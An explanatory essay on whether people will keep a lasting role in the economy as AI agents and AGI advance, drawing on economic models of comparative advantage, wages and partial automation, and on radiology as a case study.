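# Will people keep a permanent role as AI improves? The arguments and the evidence

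## Which roles people still hold, and what it would mean to keep them

Machines have taken over human work for more than two centuries without leaving most people idle. Old jobs disappeared, new ones appeared, and average wages rose. Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens the question of whether that can continue, because AI systems now do work that earlier machines mostly left to people, such as composing text, writing software and planning a job from start to finish. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree over whether people have a permanent niche, meaning a set of roles they would keep however capable AI becomes. Some argue that the roles people still fill reflect engineering limits that will pass, while others argue that some of these roles will last because they depend on law, consent and the physical world.

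Much of the argument is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input. A chatbot can explain how to chase an unpaid invoice, while an agent can find the invoice, write to the customer, and check a week later whether the money has come in. According to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), a study of AI and American jobs, agents can now plan a piece of work, operate software, send messages, notice that a plan is failing and revise it, and keep at a task for hours or days. Agents still make errors that compound over a long job, and they cannot be physically present anywhere, hold a professional licence or sign a contract.

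### A small firm in late 2026

Imagine a firm that sells spare parts for coffee machines, with one owner, two part-time packers and a rented warehouse. AI agents write and repair the software behind its website and stock records, run its advertising, send its invoices and keep its accounts. The owner does the rest. She remembers why the firm dropped a supplier last quarter, and she chose reconditioned grinders as its next project. She also walks through the warehouse on Mondays to check the stock, and she signs the contracts.

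The firm is invented but plausible. *How to use AI agents to handle marketing, meetings, invoices, and inventory* (Mukherjee, 2026) gives people who run a business alone instructions for this kind of set-up. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) profiles some who have gone further. One of them, Maor Shlomo, built Base44 in four months without employees. The service lets people make software by describing it, and he sold it to the website company Wix for $80 million in 2025. His agents sorted user feedback, picked out product ideas and tested the software, and a program he built turned each change in the code into marketing posts. He also built a customer support bot but shut it down after two weeks because he found he needed to read the complaints himself to stay close to the product.

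Base44 sold software, which is the easy case for this model. Nolan reports that the model is harder to use in industries with physical supply chains, complicated compliance rules or sales to large companies, because these need a person at too many points. The coffee-parts firm has a warehouse and suppliers, so its owner has more work that her agents cannot do.

### Five roles

Her work falls under five headings, and they cover most of what people in larger organisations still do alongside capable agents.

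Temporal continuity means carrying knowledge, commitments and lessons from one piece of work to the next over weeks, months or years. The owner knows that one supplier's gaskets cracked in the spring, and that she promised a café chain a discount in the new year. If nobody wrote these things down where an agent will look, the agent will reorder the gaskets.

Strategic direction means choosing what to aim for and which work is worth doing, rather than carrying it out. Once the owner has settled on grinders, agents can price, list and advertise them, but whether the firm should be in the grinder business at all is a strategic decision. Shlomo's agents were already proposing product ideas, which blurs the distinction somewhat but still falls short of deciding what to sell.

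Another role people still hold is physical-world synchronisation, which means keeping plans and records in step with the world by observing it and acting in it. A warehouse's stock record might list forty pumps when the shelf holds thirty-one, six of them wet because the roof leaks. An AI could not discover the leak by reasoning over the stock record. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes the same gap in car insurance, where an agent can open a claim but needs the driver to photograph the dent. A start-up called RentAHuman already lets agents book people for similar errands, such as photographing a school building or reporting on the food at a new restaurant.

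The accountable party must explain a decision, pay for any harm it causes and bear the penalty. If a reconditioned grinder catches fire, the customer will pursue the firm and its owner, no matter which agent wrote the safety leaflet. Some AI products deliberately leave accountability with the user. Bhatt notes that OpenAI's shopping agent Operator picks the goods and then hands control back at the checkout, so that the user makes the purchase.

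A decision-maker has legitimacy when the people affected accept their right to decide. When the owner cancels the Saturday shift, her packers may grumble, but they accept that the decision is hers to make. Providing legitimacy is a small role in a firm of three and a very large one in a courtroom or a parliament. Legitimacy is easily confused with accountability, but a party can have one without the other. For example, an insurer may pay for the damage caused by a bad ruling without anyone thinking the insurer was entitled to make the ruling.

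### Why a person holds the role

A role is capability-based if a person fills it because no machine yet does it as well or as cheaply. It is status-based if law, custom or a customer requires a person, whatever machines can do. If a machine could do all of the owner's work as well as she does and for less money, she would give up her capability-based roles and keep her status-based ones. Her Monday walk through the warehouse is mostly capability-based, and a few good cameras and a robot might replace it. Her signature on the lease is status-based, because a machine could reproduce it today but the copy would not make anyone the landlord's tenant.

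Dominski and colleagues build a version of this distinction into their measure of how far AI can do each occupation's work. They split thousands of job tasks into smaller pieces and had language models rate each piece, asking among other things whether a person keeps an advantage over AI. A person keeps the advantage if they do the piece more effectively, if law or an institution requires a person, or if the piece loses its value when AI does it. Only the first of these depends on capability. They also divide institutional requirements into hard ones, such as an engineer's stamp on structural plans, and soft ones, such as the expectation that clergy will lead a ceremony.

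One job can mix both kinds of role, as the worked example of a tax preparer shows. One of the rating models judged that an agent could gather the client's documents, work out the tax, enter the data and review the return on its own, which together take 80% of the time. A person would still talk with the client (12%) and authorise the return for submission (8%). These percentages are best taken as an illustration, because they come from a model's judgment of a job description, not from timing work in a real tax office. Authorising the return looks like a status-based role. Talking with the client could be either, depending on whether clients just want clear answers, which a good enough machine could give, or want to look someone in the eye before they sign. The bankruptcy lawyer Scott Bell, profiled in Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents*, has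 made a similar split in practice. His agents handle client intake, routine questions and financial paperwork, while he still acts as the lawyer.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compared how much human involvement workers wanted in their tasks with how much experts thought was technically necessary. Workers wanted more involvement than experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, but very few occupations consisted mainly of work for which human involvement was essential. A worker's preference makes a role status-based only if a law, a custom or a paying customer backs it up.

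Capability-based roles are not necessarily temporary, nor are status-based roles necessarily permanent. Legislatures can change what the law requires, as Dominski and colleagues acknowledged in the instructions they gave their rating models. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, discusses a corporation that AI agents would run themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so a court that could take these away would have leverage over it even if it feared nothing. If legislatures adopted such a scheme, part of the owner's accountability could pass to something that is not a person.

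People can keep capability-based roles even after machines are able to fill them, because cost matters too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every economically valuable task given enough compute, the computing power available to run AI systems. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) argues that AGI makes it feasible to automate any task but does not make it sensible to automate them all, since each one uses compute that might be more valuable elsewhere. A person could go on checking the coffee-parts warehouse in a world with AGI because checking it by machine costs more than it is worth.

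### Three readings of "permanent niche"

People who say that humans will always have a place in the economy may mean any of three things.

On the weak reading of the claim that people will keep a permanent role, some people are still paid to work. On the middle reading, enough work remains to support most people at a decent wage. On the strong reading, the economy or the state cannot run without people, because production would stall or government would lose its authority.

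Neither the strong reading nor the middle one implies the other. The strong reading could be true and the middle one false if the economy needed human signatories, but only a few thousand of them. Conversely, most people might earn a good living as performers, coaches and hosts, doing work that others value but that the economy could run without. Both readings imply the weak one, which is so modest that hardly anyone denies it.

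In much of the public argument, one person defends one reading and another attacks a different one. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a web forum post, makes only the weak claim in its title. A commenter replied that "comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat". A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up the least by doing it, even if another party does it better. The reply is about the middle reading, so both statements can be true. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, from the same forum, accepts that people may keep work in entertainment, professional sport and companionship. It adds that people still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than before the car, and that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

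Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is unusually explicit about which reading is at stake. He writes that a job can always exist for someone willing to take a low enough wage, so the question is whether jobs will pay well, and he doubts that they will in the long run. He adds that people could still live comfortably on dividends, welfare or charity, which means that the middle reading could fail without anyone going hungry. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* takes the optimistic side of the same question, and observes that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones.

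Restrepo accepts the weak reading, since he expects that people may still work and earn wages after AGI, but he rejects the strong one. His chapter is much milder than its title, which sounds like a denial of all three readings. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, sum up his answer as a separation of economic growth from human labour, with growth coming from computing resources instead. Listing jobs that people will still do therefore does not rebut his argument.

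### The two cases

Those who think the remaining roles are temporary point first to people's shrinking lead over AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that people still lead in reliability over long tasks, handling unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples, and physical action, but that this lead has been shrinking from one standard test to the next. Much of the evidence comes from systems of 2023 to 2025, so it probably overstates people's current lead. None of these areas looks like a fixed barrier. Better memory would give AI continuity, and robots and sensors would let it do warehouse work. Roles that depend on the status of being human may not last either. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch, and he expects that enough compute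 could make up for whatever people miss. Accountability may not require a human either, since companies already sign contracts and pay damages. On this view, rules that require a person are habits, and they will weaken once people are visibly slower, more expensive and less reliable than AI.

Those who think some roles will last can accept nearly all of that about skill. They argue that somebody still has to want the result, judge whether it is what they wanted, and answer for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as the cost of carrying out work falls towards zero, value moves to setting the intent, checking the output and taking responsibility for it. Bhatt argues that agents will keep needing people to observe the world and bear liability, since what agents need to know about the world grows faster than robots can supply it. Restrepo's example of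 the sick child is also a stronger objection to the argument from customers' preferences than to the argument from law, because a parent can choose a doctor, while a defendant does not choose a judge and the losing side in an election has to accept the winner. Being better at a task does not by itself give anyone the right to decide for other people. Yet even those who expect some roles to last do not describe them as secure. Catalini and colleagues call the present arrangement, with people supervising machines, unstable because firms that automate junior work stop training the experts who would later do the checking. Bhatt worries about what the surviving roles will be like. He writes that a clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority, while one sent by an agent to check for a fever is working as a thermometer.

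## Work and wages once computers can do every task

If people lose their remaining lead in skill, machines will be able to fill every role that depends on capability. They may not fill them all, because a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and most arguments about jobs after AGI begin with it.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose the AI system at the coffee-parts firm can write 20 product listings or answer 40 customer emails in an hour. One of the packers can write one listing or answer 10 emails in the same time. The AI is twenty times as fast as the packer at listings but only four times as fast at emails. In the time it takes to answer one email, the AI could write half a listing, while the packer could write only a tenth of one. The packer therefore has a comparative advantage in emails.

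Suppose that 40 emails arrive in an eight-hour day and the packer has four hours to spare. If the AI answers the emails, it has seven hours left to write 140 listings, and the packer writes four, for a total of 144. If the packer answers the emails, the AI writes 160. The firm gets 16 more listings by giving the emails to the slower worker.

Comparative advantage shows who should do which task to get the most output, "not what anyone gets paid", as *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts it. An hour the packer spends on emails frees the AI for 15 minutes, long enough to write five listings. If the firm cannot get any more AI time and earns $4 from each listing, it could pay the packer up to $20 an hour. If it can rent more AI time for $8 an hour, those 15 minutes cost $2, and it has no reason to pay the packer more than $2 an hour. The packer has the same comparative advantage in both cases.

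### Smith's case for well-paid work

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks people could still earn good pay even if AI becomes better than them at every conceivable task, which he grants may happen. He first made the argument in 2024 and reposted it two years later with clarifications. He argues that compute used for one task can't be used for a more valuable one. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor produces $200, but the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it to see the patient would lose $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient instead. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI would pay very well for whatever work people still do. If income per person reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

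The argument holds only if compute stays scarce relative to demand, so that the AI always has something more valuable to do than the job in question. Suppose instead that compute is so abundant that the amount needed for the doctor's appointment is worth only $300 in its next best use. The AI would then take the appointment. A human doctor who does a fifth as much good in an hour replaces $60 of compute, and can charge no more than that.

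Smith's answer to people who expect compute to become very cheap is that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the value of AI's best use rises without limit. This is the weakest step in his argument. Demand for compute would certainly grow, but the human doctor's wage depends on whether demand grows faster than supply, and the principle of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that.

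*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original post, raises another objection: a worse worker wastes valuable inputs. Few patients would choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate, and few firms would hire a person to drive a van if AI drove more safely. Explaining a job to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it. A reader replied that AI would be so expensive that customers would accept lower quality. That may be true of routine emails, but it is harder to believe of surgery, because a patient could lose more from a worse operation than they would save on compute.

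Smith himself worries most about energy. Comparative advantage protects people when AI is limited by something they don't also need, such as chips. If energy were the only limit, AI's owners might outbid people for fuel and food. He thinks chips are hard enough to make that this won't happen, and he expects governments to step in if it does. His repost recommends some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres can take. The reply to his original post observed that an argument that relies on governments in this way offers a political guarantee rather than an economic one.

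### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Restrepo's chapter, cited earlier for distinguishing work that AI can do from work worth giving it, examines what happens when compute keeps growing. Restrepo assumes that the economy develops AGI and that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit over time.

For each kind of work, the quantity done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If α is 50, then 10 hours of human work and 500 units of compute together make 20 hours' worth. Before AGI, α is infinite for some tasks, meaning that no amount of compute will do them. The first premise makes α finite for every task. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines use along with their compute. For work where customers value human contact, he assumes that α may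 be very high but is still finite.

He then divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics, decision making and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows without limit. He suggests that this may include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. The lists are only illustrations, and his placement of judges is debatable because he counts policing, which also preserves order, as bottleneck work.

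His first result is that computers eventually do all types of bottleneck work. Once AGI exists, the economy could spread its compute evenly over every task, so output can grow at least in proportion to compute, and therefore without limit. Suppose people alone do some bottleneck task. Because the number of people is fixed, so is the quantity of that work, and by the definition of a bottleneck, the value of an additional unit must rise without limit. The value of compute in its other uses does not rise as compute becomes more plentiful, so eventually somebody gains by moving compute to the bottleneck. The value of supplementary work need not keep rising, so this argument does not apply to it, and people may go on doing some of it alone.

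This is compatible with comparative advantage, which the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. His theory may seem to imply that AI and people should each specialise, as two countries would, but Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example requires only one country to do so. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. The same would happen at the coffee-parts firm if it grew until it received 4,000 emails a day. The packer could answer 80 in eight hours. The AI would answer the rest and also write the listings, and the value of answering an email would depend on the AI's cost of answering one.

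### What a person's work is worth

Once computers do all the bottleneck work, people and compute contribute to output separately. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Y is output, Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. The plus sign is bad news for wages. Today, better computers usually make the people who use them more productive. In Restrepo's AGI economy, a new data centre adds output of its own and leaves the worker's contribution where it was.

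Once computers can do every task, a worker's wage is the value of the compute their work saves. If it takes 100 chips to replace a worker and each chip rents for $2 an hour, nobody will pay that worker more than $200 an hour, because renting the chips would be cheaper. If better algorithms cut the number of chips to 5 and the rent stays the same, the worker can earn at most $10 an hour.

The ceiling on the worker's wage depends on the assumption about rent. If the same advance let computers do every kind of work with one-twentieth as many chips, each chip would produce twenty times as much. In Restrepo's model, the rent on a chip would then rise to $40, and the ceiling would still be $200. The worker loses when the number of chips needed to do their job falls faster than the number needed for other jobs.

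People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than this ceiling, because automating their work would be profitable if they earned more. Restrepo explains that their jobs survive because so many people are available to do them that wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

Restrepo writes only that much of today's work "may never be automated", and his model does not estimate how much. The headline of a press account of the chapter, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), presents this possibility as a prediction, which makes the news sound better than it is.

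### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. In Restrepo's model, it cannot exceed people's share of total compute, H/(Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace all workers and Q is the compute that machines supply. This limit tends to zero as Q grows. If replacing each worker requires 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is within the range of estimates he cites for the human brain, then H for a billion workers is 10²⁶ operations a second.

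| Total machine compute (operations a second) | People's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 99.999% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.01% |

The first row uses Restrepo's figure for the world's present computing capacity, which is now too low because it rests on an estimate from early 2023. If compute doubled every year from that level, it would reach the second row in about 17 years and the third in about 30. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the human share too small to matter under any assumption about brains.

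The brain figures are a stand-in for the quantity the model uses, which is how much compute a machine needs to do a person's job. That could be far more or far less than the brain uses. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in the decade to 2003, but by 4% a year in 2015–2018. The kinds of chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

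Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, because workers can receive a smaller part of a much larger total. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds separate thresholds for the two in a model where AI and people are imperfect substitutes. Both thresholds are values of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between AI and people when their relative costs change. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but wages still rise unless it is above about 3.

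Wages can keep growing even in Restrepo's economy if AI also does the science. In that version, the resulting technology raises the output of both people and compute. His equations imply that wages then grow along with technology, although the labour share still tends to zero. In his version without scientific progress, wages level off.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy cannot be lower than they were before it. Suppose 1% of the workforce, with every skill represented in proportion, moved to a zone where nobody uses AI. Working as people did in the old economy, they would produce 1% of what workers earned then. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been contributing, which in a competitive market equals 1% of total wages in the AGI economy. If the zone produced more than the rest of the economy lost, setting it up would raise total output.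 Restrepo assumes that competitive markets have already realized every such gain, so total wages must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

The proof holds under its assumptions, but its conclusion is narrower than it seems. It applies to workers as a whole, so some can lose heavily while others gain. The "pre-AGI" economy in the proof also has no computers at all, whereas today's wages already reflect decades of partial automation. Thompson and colleagues think it much less certain that workers would be better off than they are today.

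The proof also fails if land or energy is scarce. People in the no-AGI zone need fields, buildings and power. If data centres need the same things, people in the zone have to outbid the operators, and can no longer simply go back to living as they did. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the combined income of workers and landowners would still rise. Workers who rent could still be worse off, because the gains could go to landowners.

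Barnett bases his pessimistic case on fixed resources of this kind. In his model, output depends on labour, capital and land, each with diminishing returns. AGI can multiply labour and capital but not land. If land accounts for a tenth of output, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts wages in half, unless technology doubles productivity in the meantime. Barnett thinks productivity could well grow fast enough to prevent a fall in wages for many years, but he expects it to fall short eventually because there are physical limits to invention. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

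He also explains why wages might fall below subsistence and stay there. Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell too low to live on, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If AGI can replace the missing workers, nothing pushes wages back up, and they can fall as low as the cost of running the AGI.

### The horse analogy

Horses are the usual example of workers who fell through that floor. The economist Wassily Leontief used their decline in the 1960s to illustrate what technology might do to people. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows that for a long time the comparison would have been reassuring. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport increased the demand for transport, and horses were still needed. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of coaches running between Liverpool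 and Manchester fell from 29 a day in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled in the second half of the nineteenth century. The internal combustion engine, however, could eventually replace horses in almost everything, and by 1960 the American horse population had fallen 85% from its peak.

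Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. In the same essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If that hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Cheaper goods did not keep horses in work either. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse also needed a stable, a vet and the farmer's time.

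*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds much the same pattern in simulated labour markets. In one simulation, AI enters and all fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and their coordinators' wages by 46%. In other simulations, people can get a set wage elsewhere and will not work for less, so firms eventually employ no specialists as the AI improves. Comparative advantage keeps everyone in work only while they can accept whatever their work is worth.

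*What about the horses* gives the main reply, which is that technology and equipment will make human workers more productive, while a horse could use neither. It adds that an extra person frees AIs to specialise in what they do best. A commenter objected that this second point holds only if the number of AIs is limited, because the money needed to keep a person alive could instead run another AI system that would do the job better.

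The first point is stronger, and a toy model in the discussion under the horse essay gives some idea of what it requires. In the model, investors can fund tools for people or fully automatic production, and they favour whichever is more productive. Under standard assumptions, wages hold steady if the productivity of people with tools grows a third as fast as that of automatic production. If automatic production improves by 10% a year, people with tools need to improve by more than 3%, compared with a historical rate of 1% to 2%. So the ability to use tools gives people a chance that horses never had, but their wages could still fall.

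People also vote and own property, so unlike horses, they have a say in what happens to the land they live on. This difference matters at least as much as the previous one.

### When some tasks stay out of reach

All of this assumes that computers can do every task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, vary that assumption. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by the compute needed to automate each one. Automation moves up the ranking over time. The tasks are complements, meaning that each becomes more valuable when the others become plentiful.

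Wages then depend on which of two effects is stronger. Automation lowers wages by pushing displaced workers into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines raises them by making the automated tasks plentiful and the human ones relatively scarce. If there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can rise forever. In a simulation where machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and total wages grow almost as fast.

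In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages eventually collapse if human tasks have a maximum difficulty. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little at first, then collapse before machines take the last task, because there is too little work left that only humans can do. Some people then have to compete with machines at tasks both can do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation followed by a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse in that case too, but recover from about the ninth year, as investment catches up and makes labour scarce again.

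Such a collapse is consistent with Restrepo's proof that total wages do not fall below their old level. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation, so wages fall from a peak that partial automation had created. Korinek and Suh chose their starting values to match an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. With those values, full automation cuts the wage by nearly two-thirds. At the end of his post, Smith agrees that their paper implies a large and sudden fall, though one that leaves people employed.

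In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also depend on status-based roles, which they call "nostalgic jobs", such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, which would take more than a few thousand judges, labour stays scarce and wages keep rising after full automation becomes possible. Korinek and Suh calculate that to make wages grow as fast as possible in their 20-year scenario, society would have to start holding back automation in year 14 and would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

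Fixed resources such as land or minerals can eventually make wages fall even in the optimistic case, where there are always tasks that only people can do. When these resources receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and then decline.

### The reading that the theory supports

Economic theory supports the weak version of the claim that people will keep a permanent role. As long as compute has other uses, someone will find it worth paying people to do some work, unless the pay would be too low for anyone to live on or accept.

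If computers can do every task, the strong reading is false in both models. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". A defender of the strong reading has to reject the premise and show either that computers will never be able to do some essential task or that a state cannot keep its authority without people in certain offices. The second is a political claim that neither model tests.

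The middle reading, that most people can live decently from their work, remains open. It depends on how many chips it takes to replace a person, what those chips cost to rent, how expensive land and energy become, and how much work society reserves for people. The theory shows how each of these affects wages, but it doesn't supply the numbers or guarantee a decent wage. Wages could still provide a good living if labour's share of income fell close to zero, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy could be enough. But nearly all income would then go to the owners of compute, and ownership is concentrated. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets.

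## Jobs that are only partly automated

Restrepo's long-run results describe an economy where computers can do every task. In most jobs today, AI does some of the work and a person does the rest. If AI takes over nine-tenths of a job, the person's remaining tenth can become worth more than it was before, until AI can do that too.

### When every step must succeed

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

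Suppose the coffee-parts firm needs ten steps to sell a reconditioned grinder, and a mistake at any step loses the sale. AI agents do nine of the steps and get each one right 99% of the time. The tenth step is checking that the grinder is fit to ship, which an agent with a camera gets right only half the time. If the steps fail independently, the sale succeeds with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%. If the owner does the check herself and gets it right 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 90%. If a completed sale earns $100, having her do the check adds an average of about $45 per attempted sale.

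| AI's reliability on each of the nine steps | AI's reliability on the check | Success with AI alone | Success if the owner checks | Value of her check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 19% | 38% | $19 |
| 99% | 50% | 46% | 90% | $45 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 90% | $8 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% | $0 |

The owner's check more than doubles in value when the AI gets better at the other nine steps, because fewer of the grinders she passes are lost to a mistake elsewhere. But once the AI reaches 99% at checking, she adds nothing, and the firm does better without her if her time costs more than the agent's.

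The economist David Autor wrote in 2015 that automating some steps raises "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. They conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts which add up a job's automatable tasks will overstate how many people lose work. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models a whole economy and finds that demand for human work rises while some essential steps still need people and falls once none do.

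Even if automating most of a job makes the remaining tasks more valuable, there may not be enough work for everyone who held that job. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this depends on demand. Law firms, for example, will need fewer lawyers unless cheaper legal work attracts enough new clients. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. If software handles an accounting clerk's routine entries, the clerk is left with the exceptions and the difficult clients, so fewer people qualify for the job and those who do may earn more. If software handles the hardest part of a job, more people qualify, and pay may fall even as employment rises.

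### Two routes to the last task

How a worker moves from the $45 row of the table to the $0 row depends on what limits automation. Restrepo works out two extreme cases. In both, all work is bottleneck work, and people with a given skill can do several tasks, some of which take more compute to automate than others.

In one case, methods for automating the work exist, but compute is too valuable to use on all of it. Firms begin with the tasks that need the least compute. Workers gradually move from each of these into the remaining tasks, and their wages fall for a while. Firms automate the task that needs the most compute only when the worker's wage has risen to the cost of the compute needed to do it. The wage does not drop suddenly at that point, because the machine costs as much as the person. From then on, the wage follows the value of compute, which declines towards its long-run level.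 Restrepo shows that total wages rise throughout, even though particular groups do badly for a time.

In the other case, compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for an algorithm that works. They adopt it as soon as it appears, so people lose the task all at once. Their pay may jump up or down, depending on how much the new method raises productivity. When the last task that uses their skill is automated, they have no other task to move to, and their pay must fall. For example, a specialist might earn $300 an hour because nobody has found a way to automate her work, although the compute to do it would cost only $100 an hour. Once somebody found a way, her wage would drop to $100, because she would lose the $200 premium she earned when there was no other way to get the work done.

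High pay for a task could mean either that machines are far from being able to do it, or that it is the last obstacle to automating a valuable job and many people are trying to automate it.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a slower form of automation that depends on accumulating data. In one case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, and stood at 10% after ten years, it would be 5% after twenty years and 1% after a hundred. People would always have some tasks left, but in the version of the model where capital also accumulates, their long-run wages stagnate while the economy grows explosively.

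### Radiology

People on both sides of the argument cite radiology, the branch of medicine in which doctors read X-rays and other scans. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

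Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies physicians' labour markets, told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past ten years. Fortune reports that radiologists' salaries have reached $571,000. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025. In 2026 they offered 1,241 and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

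Hinton was much more accurate about the technology. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that regulators have cleared. These products mark possible tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue, measure organs, sharpen blurred images and help draft reports. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes some that also suggest a diagnosis. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analysing images, and that he expects radiologists to work alongside AI.

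One explanation for why radiologists still have jobs is that reading scans is only part of their work. They also compare scans with the patient's history, advise surgeons, decide hard cases and sign the report. If this is right, AI improves some steps in radiology and people do the others, as in the grinder sale.

Another is growing demand for scans. Populations are ageing, and doctors order more scans when they become faster and cheaper to read. Hospitals also seem to be buying AI to handle more scans with the staff they have, not to replace the people who read scans, according to a market report summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). The same report found that how widely a tool spreads depends on whether insurers pay for it, so accuracy alone does not determine adoption.

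Another explanation is that the United States trained too few radiologists. Marit Health, a company that writes about doctors' careers, points out that Congress froze federal funding for training posts in 1997. Of the first 200 posts Congress added after 2021, six went to diagnostic radiology. The share of final-year American medical students applying to radiology also fell, from around 5–7% in the 1990s to 3.8% in 2015. Marit Health partly blames talk of automation for the fall, but the 2015 low came a year before Hinton's remark.

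The tools may also cover fewer cases than their number suggests. Gans argues that AI does well in the minority of cases where it has plenty of cleanly labelled images, and that somebody still has to know which tool to use on which scan.

These explanations can all be partly right, but they imply different futures. A shortage of trainees would keep pay high even if AI reduced the work per scan, and would end once hospitals had trained enough people. Gaps in the data will last only until somebody fills them. Demand could keep growing for a long time, but if AI could do every step, the extra scans would mean more work for AI. Only signing the report is a status-based role, and nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would need if nothing else remained. The boom in radiology therefore refutes the claim that good image-reading software quickly ends the profession, but it doesn't show whether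 the profession will last.

### The case that people will stay

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used radiology as an example in his keynote at a large machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He and Sayash Kapoor had earlier written *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect its effects to spread slowly, as those of electricity did. They still expect the effects to be large, and compare them to those of the industrial revolution.

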